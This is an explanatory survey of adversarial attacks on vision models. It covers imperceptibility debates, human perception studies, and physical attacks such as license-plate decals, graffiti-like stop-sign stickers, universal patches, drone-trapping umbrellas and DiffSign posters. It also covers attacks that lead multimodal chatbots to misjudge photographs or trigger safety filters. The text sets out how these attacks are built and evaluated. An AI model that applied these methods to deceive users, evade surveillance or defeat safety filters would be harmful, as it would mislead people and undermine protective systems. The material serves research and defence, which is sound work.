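An attack that makes a system produce no output is harder to catch this way. American police now use plate readers for general surveillance as well as for issuing tickets. If a reader fails to register a passing car, nobody receives a wrong ticket, and there may be no record for anyone to review. Two recent projects aim to confuse these readers while leaving the plate legible to people. The Decoder describes "adversarial noise" developed for this purpose by Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, and Carscoops reports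 that his version is a decal with small dots. The Blaze reports on a patterned plate frame whose maker claims that it cuts a reader's confidence that it has detected a plate from 0.84 to 0.

The drivers still have to consider police officers, who can read the plate and stop the car. A Florida law that took effect in October 2025 made obscuring a plate a crime rather than a traffic violation, according to Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025). Carscoops thinks the law may also cover such decals, though most people probably couldn't spot one without help. The drivers therefore have good reasons to be subtle, but a frame that an officer mistakes for decoration would work as well as an invisible change. Other opponents of the cameras don't try to be subtle. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance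 cameras* (2026) describes a growing movement against plate readers, in which one protester was inspired by a Florida man who had used a pool skimmer.

### Whether any attack has to be invisible

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had searched for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation and had found no compelling example. They acknowledged that subtlety often helps, because an attacker may be able to deny a subtle attack more easily or keep using it for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't manage an indistinguishable change can try a more visible one or start from a different input.

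Suppose a faint change makes a model err in 40% of attempts and never arouses suspicion, while a bold one makes it err in 90%. If an observer foils a third of the bold attacks that would otherwise have worked, 60% of attempts still succeed. By success rate alone, the faint change is better only if the observer foils more than five in nine of those attacks. But an attacker who gets caught may also lose all future attempts, so deniability and longer use can make the faint change the better choice even when the observer foils fewer.

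The first challenge came within months. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studied ad-blockers that find adverts by their appearance, and called them "a perfect example" of a case that fits the standard rules. An advertising network can download the ad-blocker and study how it works. It has to get a particular advert through, so it can't keep trying new ones until one happens to pass. Regulations also require adverts to be recognisable, which limits what a law-abiding network can do to the "AdChoices" logo that some blockers look for. The user should also be unaware of the attack. The researchers misled all seven visual detectors they tested, with a 100% success rate, using changes they describe as imperceptible.

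This is a good argument for small changes, though it doesn't quite show that they must be indistinguishable. The user installed the blocker to avoid adverts, so they know it has failed when they see one. They have never seen the unaltered advert, and the altered one only has to look like a normal, attractive advert. In a stranger variant, one Facebook user posts an altered picture that makes the ad-blocker hide another user's post. People running the blocker don't see the hidden post, so only the altered picture could make them suspicious. Later work on ad-blockers was less concerned with perception. *A4* (2020) concerns a blocker that also examines a page's structure, and the altered page has to remain valid while the advert keeps working.

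Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case against the 2018 statement. People ask chatbots to check whether a photograph is genuine or a medicine is safe, and assume the chatbot sees what they see. If the picture visibly showed something else, they would know the answer didn't apply. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that in such cases "imperceptibility itself is the property that enables harm". In one test, they altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events, including the moon landing, to match the words "fake news". They asked each of six models about each photograph five times, and the models called the events fake in 37.5% to 100% of their answers.

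But the changes were not invisible, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their tests let each colour value change by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people identified pictures with changes of that size as altered more than 80% of the time. Those people knew to look for alterations, which most chatbot users don't. For the medicine boxes, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 32, the same value that Elsayed and colleagues had chosen so that people would notice the noise. Zhang and colleagues also tested how much less often the attack succeeds with smaller changes. When they tried to make four models mistake one celebrity for another, a limit of 4 almost never worked, and a limit of 16 worked far more often.

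So the attack needs a user who recognises what the picture shows and suspects nothing. This requirement combines the content-preserving and non-suspicious rules, but is still looser than indistinguishability. Zhang and colleagues add that fooling only some users may be enough, for example to spread a rumour. The 2018 statement by Gilmer and colleagues still holds as worded, but it is now less reassuring, because ordinary small noise works against widely used products and the user has little reason to question it.

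The observer also differs between these attacks. A seller might alter a product's photograph so that a shopping assistant recommends the product. Zhang and colleagues treat the observer as an auditor who may inspect the photograph later, so the seller wants to be able to deny tampering with it. When someone gets a forbidden picture past a content filter, the observer may be a viewer who wants to see it, like the boxing audience.

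In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the people who see the altered pictures unwittingly carry out the attack. The attacker alters harmless pictures and posts them on public websites. When people later include these pictures in requests to an AI service, its safety filter wrongly blocks the requests. The researchers require the changes to be imperceptible so that people keep sharing the pictures without noticing the tampering. But people often share pictures with captions, watermarks and compression marks, so a visible but familiar-looking change might spread equally well. A blocked request could also make users suspicious, though they would probably blame the filter.

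These studies show what attackers could do, but there is much less evidence of what they have done. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify anyone who computes gradients to craft real-world attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for attacks on network security systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. It objects, among other things, that some of the attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and that academics carried out others without malice.

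The record of known attacks supports the view that attackers rarely need invisible changes, but that record is biased. Victims and investigators are more likely to discover a crude attack than an invisible one, especially if the invisible attack's outcome looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

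## Changes that people cannot see

Researchers usually rely on a norm bound to keep a change imperceptible, but the bound allows some changes that people easily see and rules out others that they would miss. Attackers have therefore looked for better ways to make changes invisible, and experimenters have tested whether they work.

### Where a norm and the eye disagree

Suppose a greyscale photograph, 299 pixels wide and 299 high, shows a black post running from top to bottom against a white wall. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns a column of white pixels black on one side of the post and a column of black pixels white on the other. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of 598, or about 24.5. Noise that changed every pixel by about 21 on the 0–255 scale would give the same ℓ2 distance. Few viewers would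 notice the shift, although most would see that much noise on a white wall.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about small shifts and rotations in general. These can fool a classifier, but a tight bound excludes them, and a bound loose enough to include them would also allow a lot of visible noise.

Experimenters can measure how badly pixel norms match human vision. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, first looked at 32 recent papers on attacks and found that 27 used these norms. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception well.

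For their experiment, they altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways each. Eight were simple changes that moved colour values towards mid-grey. The smallest affected only the red value of one pixel, others affected scattered dots or a central rectangle, and the largest affected the whole picture. The remaining two used noise that the fast gradient sign method and PGD had computed against a real classifier.

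Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time and submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original. They could go back to the original at any point, but the researchers didn't tell them what kind of change to expect. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded 26 of the 68 participants for submitting one of those pictures before step 18 or after step 22, which suggested they were probably not paying attention.

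If a norm matched human vision, people would start to notice all ten changes at the same distance from the original. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest of the ten distances by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. For ℓ∞ the ratio was between 14 and about 24, depending on the picture and on how they treated trials in which participants gave up. For ℓ2 it was between about 46 and 163. The lowest ratio for any measure they tried was 5.7, for a less common norm on one picture.

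These ratios depend on the two most extreme of the ten changes, and some of the ten were unusual. In about half of the trials with a single altered pixel, participants never noticed the change. But the mismatch also appears with more ordinary changes. On the macaw, participants typically noticed PGD noise once it altered the colour values by about 2 levels (as a root-mean-square average), but they didn't notice a shift of the whole picture towards grey until it reached 8.5 levels.

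Two of the results show that a defence that uses the common ε of 8 can cover too little or too much. On the cat, people didn't notice a change to a small central rectangle until it reached 35 levels, but the classifier called the cat a lynx from 20 levels on. The defence doesn't cover the unnoticed changes between 20 and 35 that fool the classifier. On the panda, people noticed the fast gradient sign noise at 4, so the defence also covers noise that they would see. Raising ε would help with the cat, but the defence would then cover even more visible noise on the panda.

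### Moving pixels and recolouring them together

An attacker can get around a limit on the norm by moving pixels instead of changing their brightness. For each pixel of the new picture, the attacker picks a point in the old picture to copy from, often only a fraction of a pixel away. If that point falls between pixels, the program blends the nearest ones. The blend changes gradually as the point moves, so the attacker can compute a gradient and adjust the points as PGD adjusts brightness.

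Jordan and colleagues combined this with noise, shifts and rotations. The combined attacks caused far more errors than a single kind of change, even though automated measures estimated their perceptual distortion to be the same or lower. Networks they had trained against one kind of change were still vulnerable to the others. Some of these changes were arguably not small, though. Jordan and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 3.2 pixels and mainly discuss pictures only 32 pixels wide.

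Another way is to change many pixels in step. Earlier, perturbation A turned two equal grey pixels into a darker one and a lighter one, which creates a speckle that wasn't there before. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, rule this out by requiring that a single function f recolours every pixel:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \rightarrow (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Pixels with equal colours stay equal, so outlines and shading survive even if the colours move a long way. Their attack, ReColorAdv, works as follows:

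1. Lay a coarse grid over the space of all possible colours.
2. Give each grid point a replacement colour. For a colour between grid points, blend the replacements at the eight surrounding points.
3. Limit how far each replacement may be from the original colour, and penalise replacements that send neighbouring colours in different directions. If greens get lighter, yellow-greens should too.
4. Adjust the replacements with PGD until the classifier errs.

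In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi argued that people would be less likely to notice uniform colour changes. They ran their attack, ReColorAdv, in a colour space called CIELUV, where equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences. When run on the usual red, green and blue values, the attack left bright green blotches on one example. ReColorAdv cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it cut accuracy to 3.6% even after adversarial training.

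### Hiding noise where the picture is already busy

An attacker can also use ordinary noise and choose where to put it. Noise is easier to notice on a clear sky than in gravel or leaves, which already contain a lot of irregular detail. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack based on this difference, intended to make even a person who looks straight at the altered region see nothing wrong.

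To find busy regions, they ignored colour and measured the entropy of the brightness values around each pixel:

$$S = -\sum p \log p$$

where p is the share of nearby pixels at each brightness level. If all the neighbours have the same brightness, S is zero. With 16 equally common levels and logarithms to base 2, it is 4. The attack then takes steps much like those of PGD but changes only the pixels where S is above a threshold.

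Those pixels have to change more, because the rest of the picture contributes nothing. In a demonstration with arbitrary regions, Göpfert and colleagues reduced the average strength of the attack across the picture from 0.43 to 0.04 of the maximum. The number of steps rose from 14 to 86, but the classifier still gave the wrong label with over 99% certainty.

In a test of the hidden noise, 35 people saw 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". Each of 80 photographs appeared beside itself, beside a version with ordinary attack noise and beside a version with hidden noise. Guessing would produce "identical" half the time. Participants gave that answer reliably more often than that for hidden noise and reliably less often for ordinary noise.

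Göpfert and colleagues' method made the noise in hidden attacks much harder to see, but people still saw some of it. Participants almost always called two identical pictures "identical", but they gave that answer significantly less often when one picture contained hidden noise. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the attacks as different from the originals.

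### A learned measure of distance

Entropy is only a rough guide to what people can see. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start instead from what a norm bound is supposed to stand for. Let d* be the true perceptual distance between two pictures, meaning how different they look to people, and let ε* be the distance below which people can't tell them apart. The perceptual threat model allows any altered version x̃ of a natural picture x that makes the classifier f err while staying within that distance:

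$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d^*(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon^*$$

This covers noise, moved pixels and new colours alike, as long as nobody can see them. Nobody can compute d*, however, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with a measure called LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. ("Patch" here means a small piece of an image, not an adversarial patch.) LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures:

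1. Run each picture through the network and record the numbers that several of its layers produce. At each location a layer produces many numbers, one for each feature it responds to.
2. Scale the numbers at each location so that their ℓ2 norm is 1. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Divide by the square root of the number of locations in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the results into one long list, φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

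The LPIPS distance between images x and x̃ is d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂, where φ represents the features a network detects in an image. A faint one-pixel shift barely changes these features, so its LPIPS distance can be small even if its pixel distance is large.

To check LPIPS against people, Laidlaw and colleagues ran a test based on just noticeable differences. Participants saw one picture for a second, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other picture for a second, and had to choose "same" or "different". The researchers gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Guessing would give 50% "different", but people who see no difference tend to answer "same". When the two pictures really were the same, participants called them different only 4.1% of the time, which is the better baseline. For altered pictures, the share depended on the attack and on how large a change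 it was allowed to make:

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ℓ∞ of 2, 4 and 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise, ℓ2 of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Moved pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS-limited, projected steps | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS-limited, penalty method | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The recolouring results are evidence against the argument that people don't notice uniform changes. At the large limit, participants answered "different" three quarters of the time, even though they saw each picture for only a second.

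Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This high correlation is between averages, so LPIPS is good at ranking kinds of attack by how visible they are, but it could still be inaccurate for many individual pictures. Another reason for caution is that the attacks in the last two rows of the table had the same LPIPS limits, but at the medium limit people noticed one three times as often as the other. Part of the gap may be because one attack made changes closer to the limit.

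Sen and colleagues had also tried distances inside a neural network and found them worse than ℓ∞, with ratios of about 300 to 850. This is compatible with the LPIPS result because they used only the last hidden layer of one network, whereas LPIPS uses several layers. They also included changes to single pixels and reported the ratio between extremes, which can be large even when averages correlate well.

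LPIPS was useful for training even though it is an imperfect measure. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on attacks limited by LPIPS and then attacked it with five other kinds of change. It classified 32.5% of the test photographs correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained against ℓ2 noise and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ noise.

The perceptual threat model excludes visible patches by definition. Anyone can see a bright sticker on a photograph of a cat, so the perceptual distance from the original exceeds ε*. Laidlaw and colleagues assign such patches to a wider "unrestricted" threat model, which covers every picture that people and the classifier label differently. A more accurate measure of visibility therefore doesn't help defend against stickers on a stop sign, because people can already see them.

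### Whether people can tell

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, built a patch that covers 14% of a picture and is meant to be invisible. To choose where to put the patch, their program takes every possible position, divides how much the classifier relies on each pixel by how easily a person would see a change there, and adds up the results. It treats a change as easy to see where neighbouring pixels are alike in either the horizontal or the vertical direction, which steers the patch away from clean edges as well as flat areas. The program then makes the largest changes where people are least likely to notice them, and alters each pixel's brightness but not its basic colour. The attack made four classifiers label photographs of everyday objects and animals "toaster" more than 99% of the time.

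Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 pairs of pictures, with one clean and one altered picture in each pair. All the participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. For each pair, they said whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked adversarial. The new patch had no limit on how far a pixel could change, yet participants picked out the altered picture in only 4.2% of the pairs that used it, compared with 94.5% for a patch made with PGD under a norm bound of ε = 16.

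Choosing among the four answers at random would be right 25% of the time. The 4.2% is too far below this for participants to have been guessing. Most of them presumably answered that both pictures looked clean. This is good evidence that the patch didn't strike them as tampering, but weaker evidence that they couldn't see it, because someone with a faint impression that something is off about the left picture may still prefer "both clean". If participants had had to choose the left or right picture, guessing would have given 50%, and a score reliably above that would have shown that they could see some difference.

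Participants in the other large recent test didn't have the original for comparison. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six attacks with no norm bound. Three recolour pictures, and three use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The researchers explained to participants how people commonly modify pictures, for example with filters or by recolouring an area. To continue, participants had to pass a colour blindness test and pick the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

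This design does not produce a percentage correct. Someone who rated at random would give real and altered pictures the same average, which would make any attack look invisible. Fazlija and colleagues therefore added six attention checks and excluded anyone who failed two or more. They also counted an attack as invisible only if a statistical test showed that the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other. Finding no significant difference was not enough, because that can happen in a small study merely because there are too few answers.

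None of the six attacks passed when 346 people rated the pictures. The researchers used a classifier that had undergone adversarial training against small noise, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than an ordinary classifier would require. But these were published methods designed to produce natural-looking pictures, and people who saw only the altered picture could still tell that it had been changed. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, also consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks.

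Small uniform noise doesn't reliably go unnoticed either. In tests of *M-Attack-V2* (2026), an attack on AI models that take both pictures and text, people flagged 42% of the altered pictures at an ε of 16 and 27.4% at an ε of 8. How well they could detect the attack depends on how many untouched pictures they would also flag. If they would flag 25% of those, they could barely tell the two kinds apart at an ε of 8, but if they would flag only 4%, they would be detecting a good part of the attacks. Also at an ε of 8, Laidlaw and colleagues found 39%, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reported more than 80%. The attacks, pictures and viewing conditions differed, so an ε of 8 doesn't correspond to a single level of visibility.

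### What a visibility test can say about suspicion

The tests are most informative when people fail them under the best possible conditions, because a busy person without the original is unlikely to do better. Few studies come close to those conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues allowed one second per picture and Göpfert and colleagues allowed five, so a moderator who zooms in on an upload might see what their participants missed.

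A pass is much harder to interpret, because people taking the test expect alterations. Half of the pictures that Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate were altered, excluding attention checks. Suppose that a slightly odd tint is three times as common in altered pictures as in real ones. A participant who sees the tint should then think there is a 75% chance that the picture is altered. On a website where an attacker has altered one picture in 10,000, someone who sees the tint just as clearly should put that chance at about 0.03%.

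The answers also don't distinguish an attack from ordinary editing, since "different" and "definitely modified" correctly describe a photograph that somebody has brightened before posting it. Participants told the recoloured pictures apart from the originals three times out of four, but the same pictures might arouse no suspicion in an album of holiday photographs, where people expect filters and don't have the originals for comparison.

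## Visible changes that look ordinary

An attacker who alters a physical object usually has to make the change look like something people expect to see, because a change strong enough to fool the model is usually visible. The attacker has to print the pattern and a camera has to photograph it, perhaps from a moving car, and very faint patterns rarely survive both steps.

### What printers and cameras lose

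*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to making a car misread a road sign. The camera's distance and angle change constantly, and the light and weather can change too. The camera may not register small differences in brightness. Printers can't produce every colour and get some slightly wrong. The attacker also can't alter the background, as digital attacks often do.

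Distance alone can remove fine noise. Suppose a pattern brightens half the points on a sign by 8 levels out of 255 and darkens the other half by 8, at random. From far away, one pixel in the photograph may cover a hundred of these points. The changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical difference of about 0.8 levels, which is too small for an 8-bit image to record reliably. A black sticker covering the same hundred points still makes the pixel black.

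In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested how strong PGD noise has to be to work when printed. They printed it with limits of 16, 32, 64 and 128 on the 0–255 scale and photographed the results. Only noise with a limit of 128, half the full brightness range, made a wood texture pass for a street sign, and even that failed to make a sports jersey pass for an Irish terrier.

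Subtle changes can sometimes work on physical objects too. Eykholt and colleagues mention earlier work by Kurakin and co-authors, in which printed adversarial images fooled a classifier through a smartphone camera. Eykholt's team also made a full-size poster of a stop sign with a fairly subtle pattern, and it worked in every test. But an attacker would have to cover the whole face of a real sign with such a poster, which takes more work than applying a few stickers.

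### Glasses that fool face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames. The wearer could try to avoid recognition (dodging) or to pass for a particular other person (impersonation). The attacker could change only the physical things in the picture, not the picture itself, as they explain in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). Glasses suit this attacker because people expect to see them on faces.

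The colours also have to be ones that a printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues measured this with a non-printability score:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

where R is the set of colours in the pattern and P the set of colours the printer can make. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is itself printable, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. Suppose a printer can make only greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A grey of 0.5 then scores 0, while one of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024. The search for a pattern tries to keep the total low.

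The 2016 glasses worked under narrow conditions in which, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, the wearer's pose, the lighting and the distance to the camera varied little. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) presented improved glasses that could succeed at both dodging and impersonation. A road sign is a harder target because the camera captures it from many distances and angles within a few seconds.

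### Stickers shaped like graffiti

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They chose stickers that look like graffiti, because people are used to graffiti on signs and ignore it, so that the change would "hide in the human psyche". To find the pattern, they solved

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[ J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big) \Big]$$

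The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the perturbation δ to chosen areas of the sign. The attacker shapes the areas of ones like graffiti, which determines what the change will resemble before any colours are computed. The weight λ sets how heavily to penalise a large change, and NPS is the non-printability score. The loss J measures how far the classifier f is from giving the attacker's label y*, here "Speed Limit 45".

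The average 𝔼 covers many photographs x_i. Some show a real sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The researchers made others by cropping, distorting or changing the brightness of pictures. T_i rotates and resizes the stickers to match the sign in each photograph.

The averaging favours a design that works from every viewpoint over one that works very well from only one. Suppose one design yields a probability of 0.99 for the speed limit in one view and 0.05 in two others, while another yields 0.5 in all three. With the negative logarithm as the loss, the first design has an average loss of about 2.0 and the second 0.69, so the search selects the second.

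To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. This tends to concentrate the perturbation in the few places where the classifier is most vulnerable. They then used a mask to confine the perturbation to those places and computed the final pattern.

They tested the printed results on two classifiers that they had built themselves, one for American signs and the other mainly for German ones. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the driving test, they filmed with a smartphone on a car travelling at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. In 2017, the attacker's chosen label came out this often:

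| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster, subtle pattern | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | American signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures overstate the effect the stickers would have had on a car. The researchers knew everything about both classifiers, and they cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it as they had assumed when designing the attack. When they cropped the images less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in an average of 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A real car would also have to find the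 sign in the scene first, which these classifiers didn't do.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, tried something even plainer, a single black or white rectangle at the same position on every sign. Their program tested every position and many sizes instead of computing a pattern, and it nearly always found a sticker that made a classifier for American signs misread all the signs tested. But they used only three signs, in pictures from Street View, and added the stickers digitally. The most effective black sticker was 40% as wide and 50% as high as the sign. A sticker that large may cover part of the word "stop", and drivers who couldn't read the sign would have reason to question it.

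### A patch that works in any scene

The glasses and the graffiti-like stickers were made for a particular face or sign. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a round sticker that an attacker could put almost anywhere. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

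They looked for the patch p that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and A is the operation that rotates and resizes the patch as t specifies and pastes it into the picture x at location l. The average covers different pictures as well as different views. The patch therefore can't depend on what else is in the scene, so one person can compute it and others can print it. A plain picture of a toaster, which the researchers used for comparison, was much less effective at the same size. They trained some patches on four classifiers and tested them on a fifth, and these also worked, though they needed to be larger. When they tried a printed patch on an image-recognition app, it had some effect, but only when it took up a significant part of the picture.

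The patch looked strange, so Brown and colleagues also made a version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign. During the search, they cut the patch to the shape of a peace sign and penalised its ℓ2 distance from a real tie-dye pattern. Tie-dye was a good choice because people expect it to have garish swirls of colour. In their 2017 tests, the disguised patch kept much of its ability to fool the classifiers.

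They also suggested that people who notice a patch might not understand its purpose and might mistake it for art. This was a conjecture, since they didn't show the patches to anyone. The disguise would also work only where people expect art. A tie-dye peace sign on a laptop would surprise few people, but on a speed limit sign it would look more like vandalism.

### Stains, umbrellas and roadside art

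Duan and colleagues let the attacker choose a disguise to suit the place. Their 2020 method, AdvCam, borrows from software that repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. The attacker picks a region of an object and a picture of, say, rust stains. The method then searches for an image that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_m) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

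The style loss 𝓛s is low when the region has the colours and textures of the stain picture. The content loss 𝓛c keeps the original object recognisable, and 𝓛m discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. The adversarial loss 𝓛adv is low when the classifier is wrong, and the weight λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the appearance terms. The formula does not limit how much a pixel can change.

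Duan and colleagues used this method to make a street sign with natural-looking stains, which a classifier labeled as a barber's shop, and a jersey with a Pikachu logo, which it labeled as an Irish terrier. They also disguised a change to a photograph of a revolver as a price tag, and the classifier labeled the photograph "toilet tissue". In a test on 150 digital pictures, AdvCam produced the chosen wrong label for 122, or 81%. The attacked classifier had the same architecture as the one used to design the changes but was trained separately. For the printed objects, the paper shows successful examples but gives no overall success rate.

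An umbrella has a much larger surface, and people can carry it folded until they need it. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used one against drones that film or follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera picture and flies to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, as it would if the person moved away, the drone flies closer. The umbrella's pattern makes the drone's tracking model draw the box around a small part of the umbrella.

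Simple geometry shows how close the drone will come. An object of height s at distance d appears fs/d pixels tall, where f depends on the camera. If the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of height s_h, it tries to keep the box fs_h/d₀ pixels tall. Once the box covers only a fraction r of an umbrella of height s_u, the drone stops where

$$\frac{f \, r \, s_u}{d} = \frac{f s_h}{d_0}, \quad \text{so} \quad d = r \, \frac{s_u}{s_h} \, d_0$$

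If the umbrella is 60% as tall as the person and the box covers half the umbrella's height, a drone that starts 12 metres away moves in to 3.6 metres. Xie and colleagues also designed a pattern that makes the tracker lock on to smaller and smaller areas as the drone approaches.

They first tested umbrellas against tracking models whose workings they knew. An experimenter carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the box regained its original size. The drone ended up within half a metre of the umbrella in every trial with the progressive pattern and in none without it. All the umbrellas brought it within the 9-metre range of a net gun in every trial, but this is less impressive because the trials began only 6 to 12 metres away.

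Flight tests covered three commercial drones, with ten flights for each model. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within net-gun range in six flights. Two lighter drones normally follow at about 2 metres. Of these, the DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Only one umbrella worked on these drones, and its pattern resembled a standing person.

The attacks described so far alter something the model was meant to recognise or follow, or add an object to the scene. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, instead make a car see a traffic sign where people see a logo, graffiti or a piece of art. The attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching any real sign. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator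 that draws from written descriptions:

1. Describe a picture that lacks the features people use to recognise the sign, for example a stop sign with a ghost painted on it in place of the word.
2. Generate the picture and paste it into photographs of real scenes, at various angles.
3. Measure how confidently a sign detector reports a stop sign, and how well the picture matches the description without its sign-like parts.
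4. Adjust the generator's inputs to improve both measures, then generate a new picture.

The search changes the generator's inputs, so it doesn't scatter noise over the finished picture as PGD would. Ma and colleagues printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The detector they designed the posters against reported the intended sign in 83.3% of the video frames. A fake 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames, whether in sunshine, under cloud or at night. A fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night.

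A disguise can also defeat a program that looks for attacks. Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign against three defences that search pictures for adversarial patches. DiffSign still succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard. NutNet cut its success rate to 44%, but the sign detector then recognised only 4% of real signs.

Xie and colleagues found a similar problem with VOGUES, a defence that checks whether a tracked object moves like a person. An ordinary umbrella triggered its alarm 66.3% of the time, and an umbrella with a pattern adapted to evade the defence triggered it 52.4% of the time. The alarm is therefore slight evidence against an attack when the tracked person is known to have an umbrella.

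### What a disguise costs

A disguise limits which patterns the attacker can use, so the strongest disguised pattern can at most match the strongest pattern overall. In practice, how much effectiveness is lost varies a lot. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers look more like real graffiti than the abstract rectangles do, but they produced the attacker's label from only 10 of the 15 laboratory positions, while the rectangles did so from all 15. The two designs also differed in other ways, and Eykholt and colleagues suspect that the lettering didn't line up well with the regions where the classifier was weakest.

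In digital tests, DiffSign's success rate with fake stop signs fell from 82.2% to 66.9% when the attacker gave it a particular picture to imitate. An attacker who cared only about success would still use the picture if observers foiled at least 19% of the otherwise successful attacks without it and none with it.

Ma and colleagues also tested how often their detector still reported a stop sign when the picture lacked the features that make a stop sign look like one. It did so in 82% of cases without the word, 69% without the usual colour, 62% without the usual shape and 54% without all these features. An attacker can therefore remove the word, which was the most useful feature to people, with relatively little loss in detection.

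This helps explain why such a disguise is possible and suggests a defence. A detector that relied more on the word would force the attacker to put back something people can read. Ma and colleagues tested a defence called ContraNet. It caught DiffSign pictures without text but missed ones with text, even though people might not be able to read that text.

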